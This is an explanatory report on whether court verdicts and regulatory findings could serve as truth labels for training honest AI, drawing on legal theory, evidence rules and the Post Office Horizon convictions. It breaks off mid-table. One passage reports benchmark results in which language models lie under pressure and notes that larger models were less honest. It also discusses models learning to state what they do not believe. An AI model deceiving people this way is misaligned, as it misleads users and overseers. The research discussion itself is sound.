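# Are court and regulatory findings reliable truth labels for training honest AI?

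## Legal findings and the labels used to train AI

A legal finding is an official determination by a court or regulator, such as a conviction, an acquittal, a civil judgment or an agency's ruling that a company broke the rules. To teach an artificial intelligence (AI) system which statements are true, developers need statements that somebody has already marked "true" or "false". These marks are called truth labels, and good ones are hard to find for contested events. Legal findings look like a ready source because courts and agencies issue huge numbers of them, many are public, and many answer disputed questions about who did what to whom.

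Whether court and regulatory findings would work as labels for training honest AI depends on how often they match what happened, and on what a model would learn from those that do not. Most research on the accuracy of findings comes from the United States, where juries and plea bargains play an unusually large part, so applying its results to other countries requires care.

### How a model learns from a label

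A language model is a program that predicts text. In the first and longest phase of its training, it predicts the next word across a vast body of mostly human writing, so it picks up what people tend to write, including their errors. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for AI systems that avoid stating falsehoods, gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3's answer to a questioner was that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

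Labels are one way to correct this. For example, the statement "The bookkeeper moved the money in March" might have the label "true". The model produces a probability *p* that the statement is true. The training program then computes a penalty, usually −log *p* if the label is "true" and −log(1 − *p*) if it is "false", and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty. When *p* is 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 if the label is "true" and 2.3 if it is "false". The program repeats this for many thousands of statements.

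The formula does not include what the bookkeeper actually did, so a wrong label affects training as much as a right one. When the model cannot tell a group of cases apart, the penalty is lowest when *p* equals the share of those cases labeled "true", whether or not those labels are correct.

The field's vocabulary tends to hide the difference between a label and the fact it should record. TDWI's *What Is Ground Truth?*, an explainer from a trade site, defines ground truth as the label attached to each training example. That usage is common, but it leaves no word for the fact itself. Here, ground truth means the actual state of affairs, and a label is somebody's record of it. The difference matters when labels come from courts. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) trained models on the outcomes of British employment tribunals and tested them against "ground-truth labels"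 for 1,128 claims. Those labels record whether the claimant won, so they are true of what the tribunal decided but not necessarily of what the employer did.

Labels for some tasks cost almost nothing to collect. A spam filter, in TDWI's example, can learn from the emails that users move to the spam folder. Other tasks need paid experts, such as radiologists who mark up scans, but those experts can examine the scan itself. Disputed conduct is harder to label because the labeller cannot observe the event, the people who know most about it often have reasons to lie, and the labeller has no power to demand evidence such as bank records.

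Dataset builders often avoid such cases. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, excludes examples where the truth is subjective or widely debated. Another option is to use an outside body's judgments. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) used simple rules to turn professional fact-checkers' written verdicts into labels. For instance, a claim was labelled false if its verdict contained the word "false" or "scam". Even so, 6,646 claims could not be labelled true or false because they were half-true, satirical, out of date or misleading without being wrong. Fact-checkers also mostly check public claims. Courts and regulators are the bodies that routinely investigate private conduct and publish their conclusions.

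### Honesty and truthfulness

Developers who want "honest AI" may want a system that says what it believes or one that says what is true. Evans and colleagues call the first honesty and the second truthfulness, and illustrate the difference with a system that reports whether an object in the sky is a bird or a plane. Suppose the object is a plane but the system believes it is a bird. Saying "It's a bird" would be honest but not truthful, while saying "It's a plane" would be truthful on this occasion but dishonest.

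They define the properties as rules that hold for every statement S:

- Honest: if the system states S, it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, S is true.
- Truthful: if the system states S, S is true.

Honesty and true beliefs together imply truthfulness. Truthfulness does not strictly imply honesty, although Evans and colleagues think a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest, presumably because it is hard to say only true things across many subjects while believing something else. A system that believes nothing and says nothing passes all three tests, so training must also reward useful answers.

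A truth label bears on the third rule. Training compares the model's statements, not its beliefs, with the label. If the labels are right, this trains truthfulness directly. It trains honesty only indirectly, because a model whose beliefs are mostly correct can score well by reporting them.

A model's accuracy and its honesty can be only loosely linked. Ren and colleagues measured them separately. They first put a model in a situation that gave it a reason to say something false about a fact. Then they asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms, counted a consistent answer as its belief, and checked whether the earlier statement matched. They tested 30 leading models of early 2025, and none of those they reported was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation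 of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). This shows that models can get better at matching ground truth without becoming more honest, although the comparison varied the size of the training run, not the labels, and the percentages are too old to describe current systems.

Wrong labels make this worse. Suppose a court convicts a man of a theft he did not commit, and the training data mark "he stole it" as true. Suppose also that the trial record contains good reasons to doubt his guilt, and that the model has picked up on them. The model can match the label either by coming to believe that he stole it or by saying so without believing it. Evans and colleagues call the first outcome "strategic delusion" and see it as the characteristic failure of a system that must stay honest while training rewards it for saying something false. The second outcome is dishonesty. An erroneous finding could therefore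 damage more than the model's knowledge of one case.

Training models to be honest would be simpler than training them to be truthful if researchers could reliably tell what a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that they sometimes can by examining the model's internal workings, but that honesty has no working definition where they cannot. Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness as their target partly for this reason, and that choice creates the need for truth labels.

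### The kinds of finding

"The court found" covers procedures that have little in common. They differ first in the standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before a court may find a fact proved. American civil courts mostly use the preponderance of the evidence, commonly read as "more likely than not". Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, the strictest standard in use. Some findings involve no standard at all. The main kinds in the United States are these:

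| Finding | Who decides | On what standard | Did anyone neutral examine the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction after trial | A jury, or a judge sitting alone | Beyond reasonable doubt | Yes, with both sides taking part |
| Guilty plea | The defendant admits the charge; a judge accepts the plea | No trial standard; the judge generally looks for a factual basis | In outline, often from the prosecutor's summary |
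| Acquittal | A jury, or a judge sitting alone | The prosecution fell short of beyond reasonable doubt | Yes |
| Civil judgment after trial | A judge or a jury | Usually preponderance of the evidence | Yes |
| Default judgment | A judge or court clerk, after the defendant fails to respond | None on liability; the court generally treats the claimant's allegations as admitted | Usually not, except on the sum owed |
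| Settlement | The parties | None | No; a judge must approve some kinds, without deciding who was right |
| Consent order | The regulator and the company, sometimes with a judge's approval | None that settles the facts | Agency staff investigate, but nobody neutral tests their conclusions |
| Contested agency finding | An administrative law judge or the heads of the agency | Usually preponderance of the evidence | Yes, though the decision-maker often belongs to the agency that brought the case |

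Half of these rows involve a hearing where someone weighed evidence from opposing sides. In the other half, the case ended because a party conceded, settled or failed to appear. A dataset that recorded only "found liable" would give the same label to a company that lost after a six-week trial and a tenant who lost by default because they never opened the court papers.

An acquittal means the prosecution did not prove its case to the criminal standard. A developer who used one to label the statement "the defendant did it" as false would be claiming much more than the jury found.

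### The case for using findings

The alternative to using legal findings is to have people label statements for an AI company. A labeller reads a claim, perhaps searches the web for a few minutes, and moves on to the next. Labellers have no stake in the answer, and nobody challenges their decisions. TDWI observes that they disagree with one another and make mistakes, "especially on the millionth example of a long annotation task".

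At a contested trial, two sides with opposed interests spend months looking for errors in each other's account. The court can compel people to testify and companies to hand over documents that no journalist or labeller would see. Witnesses speak under oath, are questioned by the side their testimony hurts, and risk prison for perjury. Whoever decides the case should have no stake in the outcome. Judges who decide without a jury commonly publish their reasons, so outsiders can see which evidence mattered most. The loser can appeal and has a strong motive to find mistakes. The public has already paid for this process, which no AI developer could afford to build for a training set.

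Courts also rely on earlier legal findings, much as a developer using them as labels would. In England and Wales, under the Civil Evidence Act 1968, courts in later civil cases treat a conviction as proof that the person committed the offence, unless someone proves otherwise.

Court findings are also independent of the company training the AI. A court reaches its findings for reasons unrelated to AI, under rules the company did not write. If the company decided for itself which politicians took bribes, it would immediately be accused of bias, and the accusation might be fair.

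Court findings can be useful labels without being infallible, as long as they are more reliable than the other sources available for the same questions. On disputed conduct, those other sources are weak. Some label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data, is tolerable if it is random, because scattered errors tend to average out over many examples. The argument is much weaker if the noise is systematic, with errors that cluster in certain kinds of case, because a model can learn that pattern. Even labels for uncontroversial facts can contain unintended patterns. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) trained reward models, which score the answers of other models, on datasets of everyday and scientific facts, and found that these models leaned to the political left.

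The safeguards are also uneven. Juries usually give no reasons, and appeal courts seldom reweigh testimony. The argument applies fully only to findings that someone contested.

### Court-like bodies for AI statements

Evans and colleagues considered what sort of institution could decide whether an AI system had said something false. They proposed a standard that forbids "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. A certifier would test systems against this standard before release, and an adjudicator would use it to rule on challenged statements. Developers could also use the results as a training objective.

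The adjudicator they sketch is much like a court. It has ample resources, hears evidence from the people behind the system, and in at least some cases publishes a detailed account of how it reached its decision. Because full inquiries are expensive, they suggest tiers. Cheap software would screen mildly suspicious statements, and the top tier would be an exhaustive investigation, possibly with a jury of randomly chosen people who have had time to learn the subject. The lower tiers would be optimised to predict the top tier's conclusions. Training a model on court findings follows the same plan, with existing courts as the top tier.

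They do name legal systems as a relevant model, and credit them with letting each party argue its case and with allowing appeals. But they also name Wikipedia and prediction markets (where people bet on outcomes), and warn against settling too early on any one analogy. Some of what they want differs from how courts work. They want many judgments to be provisional, with evaluators revisiting them even when nobody has complained, whereas the law deliberately makes final judgments hard to reopen. On questions the evaluators cannot settle, they think a system should be free to offer an opinion with suitable caveats, while a court must normally rule for one side. They also want the adjudicator to rely on outside evidence rather than precedent. They fear that a politicised body would appoint sympathetic judges, that later rulings would build on the early ones, and that the errors would last, partly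 through AI systems that the same body had approved as truthful.

They suggest giving more weight to legal texts, textbooks and academic papers in training data. Separately, they suggest adding annotations that mark how truthful a text is. These would come from social media users or people working for the purpose, rather than from courts.

### Has anyone proposed it?

No developer or researcher appears to have publicly proposed using legal findings as truth labels for language models, by marking a statement about events as true because a court found it so. The closest proposal is in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, where the legal scholar John Nay (2023) objects that the usual feedback in AI training rests on "unsubstantiated human judgments". He proposes grounding that feedback in court opinions, which he ranks among "the highest quality and most trustworthy labeled data available".

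Nay started with more than 18,000 American court opinions that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty (the duty of a trustee or adviser to act in someone else's interest) and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. A language model then broke each opinion into steps, each with a state of the world, an action, and a "legal reward", which was positive, negative or unsure depending on the court's view of the action. A quality filter left just over 500 opinions. The best model of the time predicted the reward correctly in 78% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing.

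These labels concern whether conduct met a legal standard, and the conduct itself is included as background. In the paper's own worked example, an allegation in that background becomes a fact without any finding to support the change. The state in one step records that plaintiffs "allege" that a bank and its board breached their duty to monitor a committee. The action that follows includes, as fact, that the bank and its board "failed to review trustees' performance at reasonable intervals".

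Other work uses legal material for different purposes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) treats law as a guide to how AI systems should behave. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) labels claims about what the US Supreme Court has held. AAA-ICDR (2025), a large American arbitration provider, has an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that it trained on past awards. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that there were more than 1,500 of these. The system drafts awards for a human arbitrator to review.

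*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose training data would record only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs as fact. Nearly everything else would be recorded as a report, in the form "source S asserted claim X", with details such as the source and the date. A verdict would presumably be recorded this way too, so the data would label it true that a jury found X without labeling X itself true or false. The system would then have to estimate the probability of X from the rest of its evidence.

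## How legal truth and factual truth come apart

A guilty verdict makes a claim about the past and also changes the defendant's legal position, because the state may now punish someone it previously had to presume innocent. The philosopher John Searle distinguished these two functions with an example in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975). A man shops from a list his wife gave him, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the detective writes "bacon" when the man bought pork chops, he can fix the mistake by changing the word on his list, whereas a shopper who buys the wrong meat can't fix his mistake by editing the list.

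Searle put verdicts, along with umpires' calls, in a mixed class. They assert that something happened, but the official assertion also has effects of its own, because an institution needs disputes over facts to end. A developer who turns verdicts into truth labels is treating them purely as reports of what happened.

### Final but not infallible

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a game to explain how official rulings relate to correct ones. He was arguing against the saying that the law is whatever the courts say it is. Suppose people play cricket without an official scorer. Each player keeps score by applying the scoring rule, and they mostly agree. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. A player's own count no longer affects the result, and in one sense the score is whatever the scorer says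 it is.

But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer still has a duty to apply it. A drunk, careless or dishonest scorer may record a run when the batsman never moved. The run counts, but the ruling is still wrong. Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. A ruling in that game could not be mistaken, because there would be no other rule to judge it against. Hart argues that courts are like the ordinary scorer, who must apply a rule and can misapply it. Appeals do not remove the possibility of error, because they must end with a final authority whose members are also fallible.

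Hart was writing mainly about what the law is, not about who did what to whom, but the example of the motionless batsman involves a mistake of fact, and his argument also applies to factual findings. He points out that a player who announces the score after a scorer has been appointed is still assessing the game, not predicting what the scorer will write down. A model trained to reproduce legal findings learns to make that prediction instead. A good predictor of the scorer and a good judge of the game give the same answers until the scorer makes a mistake, so nobody could tell them apart until then.

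Hart sets a limit on error. If the scorer's rulings were often plainly wrong, either the players would stop accepting them or the game would have turned into scorer's discretion. This limit applies only to errors that people can see, so it doesn't guarantee that most court findings are accurate. Everyone at the ground can see that a batsman stood still, but a court may have to decide who emptied a till when nobody in the courtroom saw it happen. It could get many such questions wrong without anyone noticing.

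### Two kinds of truth, and whether courts care about both

In his 1999 article *Formal Legal Truth and Substantive Truth in Judicial Fact-Finding*, the American legal theorist Robert Summers called whatever the court finds "formal legal truth" and what happened "substantive truth". These correspond to legal truth and factual truth in this report. Summers held that the two generally coincide in a well-designed system. The legal philosopher Giovanni Tuzet quotes this claim with approval in *Arguing on Facts* (2013), but adds in a footnote that one may suspect it is unrealistic.

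Legal truth can diverge from factual truth because of a failure, such as an incompetent judge. Summers was more interested in cases where a legal system is built to allow the gap in order to protect other values, and called this "rational divergence".

The Canadian legal scholar Nayha Acharya (2019) goes further in *Adjudicating Uncertain Facts*, arguing that a finding's validity depends on procedure rather than accuracy. A civil court has to decide even though it cannot know for certain what happened. Once a judge has heard the permitted evidence and applied the right standard of proof, an uncertain proposition becomes a "legal fact", which the court treats as true and which stays valid even if it is wrong. If a judge mistakenly demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt in a negligence claim, the finding would be invalid even if it were correct. A higher court that overturns a finding may therefore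 be correcting the procedure without judging whether the finding was accurate.

Tuzet borrows an example of a valid but false finding from the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Dmitri did not kill his father, but the jury heard evidence against him and found that he had. The judge then had a duty to sentence him. Procedural law justified the sentence even though criminal law, which punishes killers, did not. Bulygin argues that people can call the verdict a mistake only because the trial was supposed to establish who killed the father.

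Theorists disagree about what a court means when it declares something proved. Jordi Ferrer reads "it is proven that *p*" as "there is sufficient evidence for *p*", which can be true when *p* is false. Tuzet objects that nobody can sensibly say "I have the proof that *p*, but *p* is not true", and concludes that a claim to have proved something is a claim that it is true. On this view, if *p* turns out to be false, the court only thought it had proved *p*. Ferrer's reading is safer for labelling because the labels would be statements about evidence, which a later discovery about the facts would not make false.

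Courts, however, do not usually word their findings Ferrer's way. In *The Evidence or the Event?* (1985), the Harvard law professor Charles Nesson argued that this is because the legal system needs verdicts that the public will accept as statements about the event. In his view, people who take a conviction to mean "he did it" learn to obey the law, while people who take it to mean "the prosecution had enough evidence" learn to leave less evidence. This would explain why courts resist verdicts based on bare statistics, which lead the public to think about the odds.

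In *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, Shaviro discusses Nesson's well-known example of 25 prisoners in a yard. Twenty-four of them join in killing a guard while the last hides in a shed. Any prisoner picked at random is 96% likely to be guilty, yet many people would balk at convicting one on that basis. Shaviro suggests that the starkly numerical form of the evidence may be part of the reason.

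If Nesson is right, the confident wording of a judgment is poor evidence of how sure the judge was. A judge who thinks it 60% likely that a driver ran a red light will normally write that the driver ran it, and a model trained on that sentence cannot recover the 60% estimate.

Courts still assume that the truth can in principle be discovered and that a just decision depends on getting the facts right. The comparative lawyer Mirjan Damaška defended this view in *Truth in Adjudication* (1998) against theorists who doubted that objective knowledge was possible. As Tuzet recounts, Damaška allowed three exceptions. First, some lawsuits are meant to settle a point of law. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the facts about who had advised whom on contraception mattered much less than whether a state could ban its use. Second, in many civil suits, ending the quarrel matters more than finding out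 who was right. Third, criminal procedure protects people from abuse by officials, which sometimes makes its findings less accurate.

This seems the better account of what courts are trying to do, and it is why findings are worth considering as labels. But it gives no estimate of how often courts succeed. The exceptions also cover most civil disputes and part of every criminal case.

### Rules that create the gap

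Much of the divergence comes from particular rules, and they do not all push in the same direction.

**Excluded evidence.** If police find a stolen watch while searching a flat without the required warrant, an American judge may exclude it, and a jury that never hears about it may acquit the thief. Other exclusions are meant to improve accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* gives the example of hearsay. A witness generally may not report what an absent person said in order to prove that it was true, although people rely on such reports every day. Summers defended the rule partly because jurors may give too much weight to a speaker who cannot be cross-examined, and partly because it pushes the parties to bring the actual witness to court. The rule can still exclude the one piece of evidence that would have settled a case correctly. Jeremy Bentham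 and, more recently, the philosopher Larry Laudan wanted courts to admit as much evidence as possible. Eunseol Lee (2025), in *The Pursuit of Truth and the Justification in Legal Fact-Finding*, replies that admitting more evidence does not by itself make the conclusions accurate.

Attorney-client privilege can keep reliable evidence out of court and leave a false finding in place. In 1982 a gunman killed a security guard at a McDonald's in Chicago, and a jury wrongly convicted Alton Logan. Another man, Andrew Wilson, had told his two lawyers that he was the killer. They could not reveal a client's confession, so they locked a signed statement in a box and kept silent until Wilson died in 2007. Logan spent 26 years in custody.

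**Time limits.** If a patient sues a surgeon a week after the deadline, the court dismisses the case, and the surgeon wins without the court considering whether the operation was done carefully. Deadlines apply to evidence too. Acharya describes the Canadian test for new evidence on appeal, under which courts consider whether the evidence would probably have changed the result and whether the party could have found it before trial with reasonable diligence. A court may therefore exclude a decisive document because a lawyer was slow to look for it.

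A presumption requires the court to assume one fact once someone has proved another. *The Jury and the Risk of Nonpersuasion* (1971) mentions disputes over whether a driver had the owner's permission to use a car. The owner is better placed to know, so the court may require the owner to prove that there was no permission. An owner who cannot prove this loses, even if the driver had no permission. The law sometimes bars the person who most wants to rebut a presumption from doing so. In *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989), blood tests showed a 98.07% probability that Michael was a girl's father. California law presumed that her mother's husband, Gerald, was the father, and the US Supreme Court upheld the law.

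A court may accept a fact without checking it because the parties agree on it. For example, two companies in a dispute over unpaid bills may agree that a delivery arrived on March 3 because neither wants to pay for a witness, and the judge adopts that date. Sometimes a court merely assumes facts in order to decide a question of law. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the landmark negligence case in English and Scottish law, a woman said she fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposed snail. The House of Lords assumed her account was true, ruled that a manufacturer could owe her a duty of care, and sent the case back. The parties then settled, so no court ever determined whether there was a snail in the bottle.

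In a default judgment, a court treats the defendant's silence as an admission, on the theory that anyone with a defence would have turned up. That theory fails if the defendant never heard about the case. In 2009 New York's attorney general sued to throw out about 100,000 default judgments against consumers, alleging that a company hired to deliver the court papers had often failed to deliver them.

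Different legal rules cause different errors in the labels. Time limits and the exclusion of illegally seized evidence mostly help defendants who did what the other side alleges, while default judgments produce findings against people who may have done nothing wrong. These errors would be concentrated in debt cases, old injury cases and drug searches, which makes them systematic label noise. In principle, a developer could remove some of them, because a docket usually shows that a case ended in default or on a time limit, but evidence that the jury never heard is much harder to trace.

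### "Not guilty" and "innocent"

People misread acquittals as findings of innocence. A jury that thinks the defendant probably did it, but is not sure, must acquit, just as a jury certain of the defendant's innocence must. Laudan (2010), in *Need verdicts come in pairs?*, calls the meaning of an acquittal "highly ambiguous" for this reason. Labeling "the defendant did it" as false after an acquittal can give a dataset contradictory labels, because a civil jury can properly find the same defendant liable without cancelling the acquittal. In 1995 a Los Angeles jury acquitted the former football star O. J. Simpson of two murders, and in 1997 a civil jury found him liable for the same two deaths.

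Scotland's three verdicts did not clearly separate innocence from doubt about guilt. For a long time, juries could choose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven". The last two had the same legal effect, acquittal, and the law never defined the difference between them, although the natural reading is that "not guilty" meant innocent and "not proven" meant doubtful. Whiteley's *Three-Verdict Problem* finds eight plausible meanings for "not proven" in the verdict's intellectual history, and proposes reserving "not guilty" for jurors who believe that the accused did not commit the crime. Actual jurors had no such instruction. *Scottish Jury Research* (2019), a government-commissioned study of 64 mock juries, found that participants held inconsistent views about what "not proven" meant and how it differed from "not guilty".

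In *'Not Guilty'* (2016), Laudan nevertheless tries to estimate an error rate from "not proven" verdicts, which he reports made up 27% of acquittals in Scottish murder cases. He treats these as verdicts of "probably guilty" and concludes that between a quarter and a third of Scottish acquittals were false. The figures do not support that conclusion. Some of those juries may have been undecided, or may have chosen "not proven" as a compromise between members who disagreed. Even a jury that thought the accused was probably guilty could have been wrong. The calculation also ignores any guilty people whom juries found "not guilty".

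In September 2025, the Scottish Parliament voted to abolish the "not proven" verdict for trials beginning on or after January 1, 2026. An outsider can learn no more from an acquittal in one of those trials than from an English acquittal.

A court can overturn a conviction without finding that the person is innocent. In 1997 an English jury convicted Victor Nealon of attempted rape. Years later, tests on the victim's clothing found DNA from an unknown man and none from Nealon. In 2013, after Nealon had spent 17 years in prison, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction as unsafe. The government refused him compensation. The law, which Parliament tightened in 2014, requires compensation only if a new fact shows beyond reasonable doubt that the person did not commit the offence. In the government's view, the DNA did not prove Nealon's innocence because the unknown man might not have been the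 attacker.

Nealon argued that this violated the presumption of innocence, because it required someone the courts had cleared to prove he had not committed the crime. The UK Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2019, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected it in June 2024, by twelve votes to five. The majority reasoned that refusing Nealon compensation meant only that he had not met a demanding test of innocence, and did not amount to calling him guilty.

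The statement "Nealon did it" therefore has no usable label. The conviction no longer supports "true", quashing it did not establish "false", and the officials who refused compensation made no finding of guilt. Someone who looked at the DNA would probably conclude that he was innocent, but that would be their own judgment, not a legal finding. How often convictions are false is a separate question, and the evidence for it comes from exonerations and DNA retesting.

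### How far courts trust one another

Courts regularly have to decide whether an earlier court's conclusion is good evidence of what happened, and an AI developer would face the same question. Courts answer it more cautiously than one might expect.

In *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943), the English Court of Appeal refused to admit a driver's criminal conviction for careless driving as evidence when the owner of the other car in the collision sued. It reasoned that the conviction showed only that another court had held an opinion about the driving, and that the civil court had to form its own from the evidence in front of it.

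Many lawyers thought this absurd, because a claimant had to prove again what the prosecution had already proved to a higher standard. The Civil Evidence Act 1968 reversed the rule for convictions and made them conclusive in libel cases. If a newspaper calls someone convicted of theft a thief and that person sues, no evidence of innocence can rebut the conviction. But Parliament left most of *Hollington* in place. One civil court's findings are still generally not evidence in another civil case between different parties, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Ward v Savill* in 2021.

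American federal courts draw the line in a similar place. Rule 803(22) of the Federal Rules of Evidence admits a final conviction as evidence of a fact, subject to conditions:

- The conviction followed a trial or a guilty plea. A plea of "no contest", in which the defendant accepts punishment without admitting the crime, does not qualify.
- The crime was punishable by death or by more than a year in prison. People often do not bother to fight minor charges such as traffic offences.
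- The fact was essential to the judgment. A remark that the court made in passing does not count.
- If prosecutors are using the conviction to prove a fact against a defendant, it must be that defendant's own conviction and not, say, an accomplice's.

The rule does not admit acquittals as proof of innocence or cover ordinary civil judgments. American courts sometimes hold a party to an earlier civil finding under a different doctrine, which applies only if that party had a full and fair chance to contest the finding. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), a financial regulator had already proved at trial that a company misled its shareholders, and the Supreme Court let the shareholders rely on that finding in their own suit against the company.

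Regulators' reports are somewhat easier to admit as evidence. Rule 803(8) lets civil courts admit factual findings from an official investigation unless the opponent shows that the circumstances make them untrustworthy.

Some of this caution has little to do with reliability. Courts think it unfair to bind people who never had a hearing, and an AI developer has no such duty to the parties. But several of the conditions do relate to the chance of error, such as whether the fact mattered to the outcome and whether the loser had a reason to fight. A developer who labeled every factual sentence in every judgment as true would be trusting courts far more than they trust one another.

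### The Post Office convictions

From 1999 the British Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, made by Fujitsu, in thousands of branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran many of these branches, began to see shortfalls they could not explain. Their contracts made them responsible for losses. Over the next decade and a half, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases involving the system. The Post Office itself was the prosecutor in about 700 of these cases.

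Many of the defendants pleaded guilty, some of them to false accounting after prosecutors agreed to drop a charge of theft. Others contested the charges, including Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey and was tried in 2010 on a charge of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers blamed Horizon and called a computer expert, while a Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Judged by procedure alone, this was the best kind of finding, because a neutral jury reached it on the criminal standard of proof after a contested trial with experts on both sides.

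The civil courts had reached the same view of the software. In 2005 the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, over a shortfall of about £26,000. Castleton could not afford a lawyer. In January 2007 the judge found that Horizon had been "working properly in all material respects" and ruled against him.

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. In the Post Office prosecutions, Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence, and the Post Office failed to disclose much of it to defendants. This undermined the main safeguard of an adversarial trial, because the defendants had a motive to find the errors but lacked the evidence they needed to do so. Each conviction also made later defendants harder to believe.

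In December 2019, in a case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters, the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that its earlier version had not been "remotely robust". In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It held that the prosecutions had been an abuse of the court's process because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's faults or disclose them properly. Individual appeals were slow, and by early 2024 the courts had overturned only about a hundred convictions. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed the remaining convictions that met its criteria in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, all on May 24. Scotland passed its own act soon afterwards.

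A dataset built from these findings in 2015 would have labeled hundreds of statements such as "this sub-postmaster stole from the Post Office" or "this sub-postmaster falsified the accounts" as true. It could also have labeled "Horizon was working properly" as true, based on the Castleton judgment. A developer checking the labels for consistency would have found no problem, but their agreement was weak evidence that they were correct, because so many of them depended on the same software and the same undisclosed faults. Under English libel law, a newspaper that called Misra a thief in 2015 could have relied on her conviction as conclusive proof.

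From December 2019 the dataset would have contradicted itself, because it would have included both a finding that Horizon could produce false shortfalls and hundreds of convictions that relied on Horizon's figures. Those convictions stayed in force for up to four and a half more years.

Switching every "true" label to "false" after the 2024 Act would go beyond what Parliament decided. The Act quashed convictions by category, using criteria such as the offence, its date and whether the branch was using Horizon, and nobody reviewed the evidence against each person. Ministers said openly that it would probably clear some guilty people, and that they accepted this in order to clear the innocent quickly. For most of these people, "false" is surely much closer to the truth than "true" was, but the Act does not identify the exceptions.

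The Act also left some doubtful findings in place. It excluded convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld, so people who had appealed early and lost kept their convictions, while others who had never appealed were cleared. It covered only criminal convictions, so it did not affect the 2007 civil judgment against Castleton. A developer who updated the labels based only on the Act would have changed those for the quashed convictions but kept "Horizon was working properly" marked as true.

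## What a standard of proof says about the chance of error

A standard of proof sets the lowest confidence at which a court may find against someone. How often the court is wrong depends on how far its confidence exceeds that minimum across its cases, and on whether that confidence is justified. A developer therefore can't infer from the standards alone that civil judgments are right a little over half the time, or convictions about nine times in ten. Lee Castleton lost his case on the civil standard and Seema Misra lost hers on the much higher criminal one, but both courts relied on faulty records from the same accounting system.

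### Where the threshold comes from

Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, gives one way to derive a standard of proof. Suppose that, after hearing the evidence, a court assigns probability *p* to the defendant having done what the other side alleges. Let C1 be the harm from a false finding against the defendant, such as a false conviction, and C2 the harm from a false finding in the defendant's favour, such as the acquittal of a thief. Assume that correct findings do no harm.

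If the court finds against the defendant, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1. If it finds for the defendant, the expected cost is *p* × C2. Finding against the defendant is the cheaper choice when

(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2,

which rearranges to

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

In an ordinary dispute over money, an undeserved loss is about as bad for one side as for the other, so the threshold is 0.5, which matches the preponderance of the evidence. For criminal cases, the usual starting point is the English jurist William Blackstone's statement in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* (Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson) traces the common figure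 of 90% to Blackstone's ratio.

The US Supreme Court weighed the harms of mistaken decisions in much this way in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), which *Burdens of Proof* (McCauliff, 1982) discusses at length. New York could permanently end parents' rights over their children on a preponderance of the evidence. The Court thought it worse to break up a family by mistake than to leave a child in foster care by mistake, since a later hearing could still free the child for adoption. It therefore required "clear and convincing evidence", a standard between the usual civil and criminal ones.

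The law does not give jurors values for C1 and C2, so they may supply their own. In a dissertation that used a mock car-theft trial, MacCoun proposed that irrelevant details, such as the defendant's attractiveness, affect verdicts by changing how bad each mistake seems to the juror. Conklin reports in *Reasonable Doubt Ratcheting* that jurors raise the standard to acquit defendants they sympathise with and lower it to convict those they do not. If real juries do this, unlikable defendants will be falsely convicted more often, which would make the label noise systematic.

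### A threshold is not an error rate

Suppose a court is perfectly calibrated, so that 55% of the defendants in cases it rates at 0.55 did what the other side alleges, and the same match holds at every other probability. It rates 500 cases at 0.55 and 500 at 0.95. In the 0.55 group, 275 defendants did it and 225 did not, while in the 0.95 group, 475 did it and 25 did not.

| | Civil standard (above 0.5) | Threshold of 0.91 |
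|---|---|---|
| Findings against the defendant | 1,000 | 500 |
| Of these, wrong | 250 (25%) | 25 (5%) |
| Findings for the defendant | 0 | 500 |
| Of these, wrong | None | 275 (55%) |
| Wrong findings in total | 250 | 300 |

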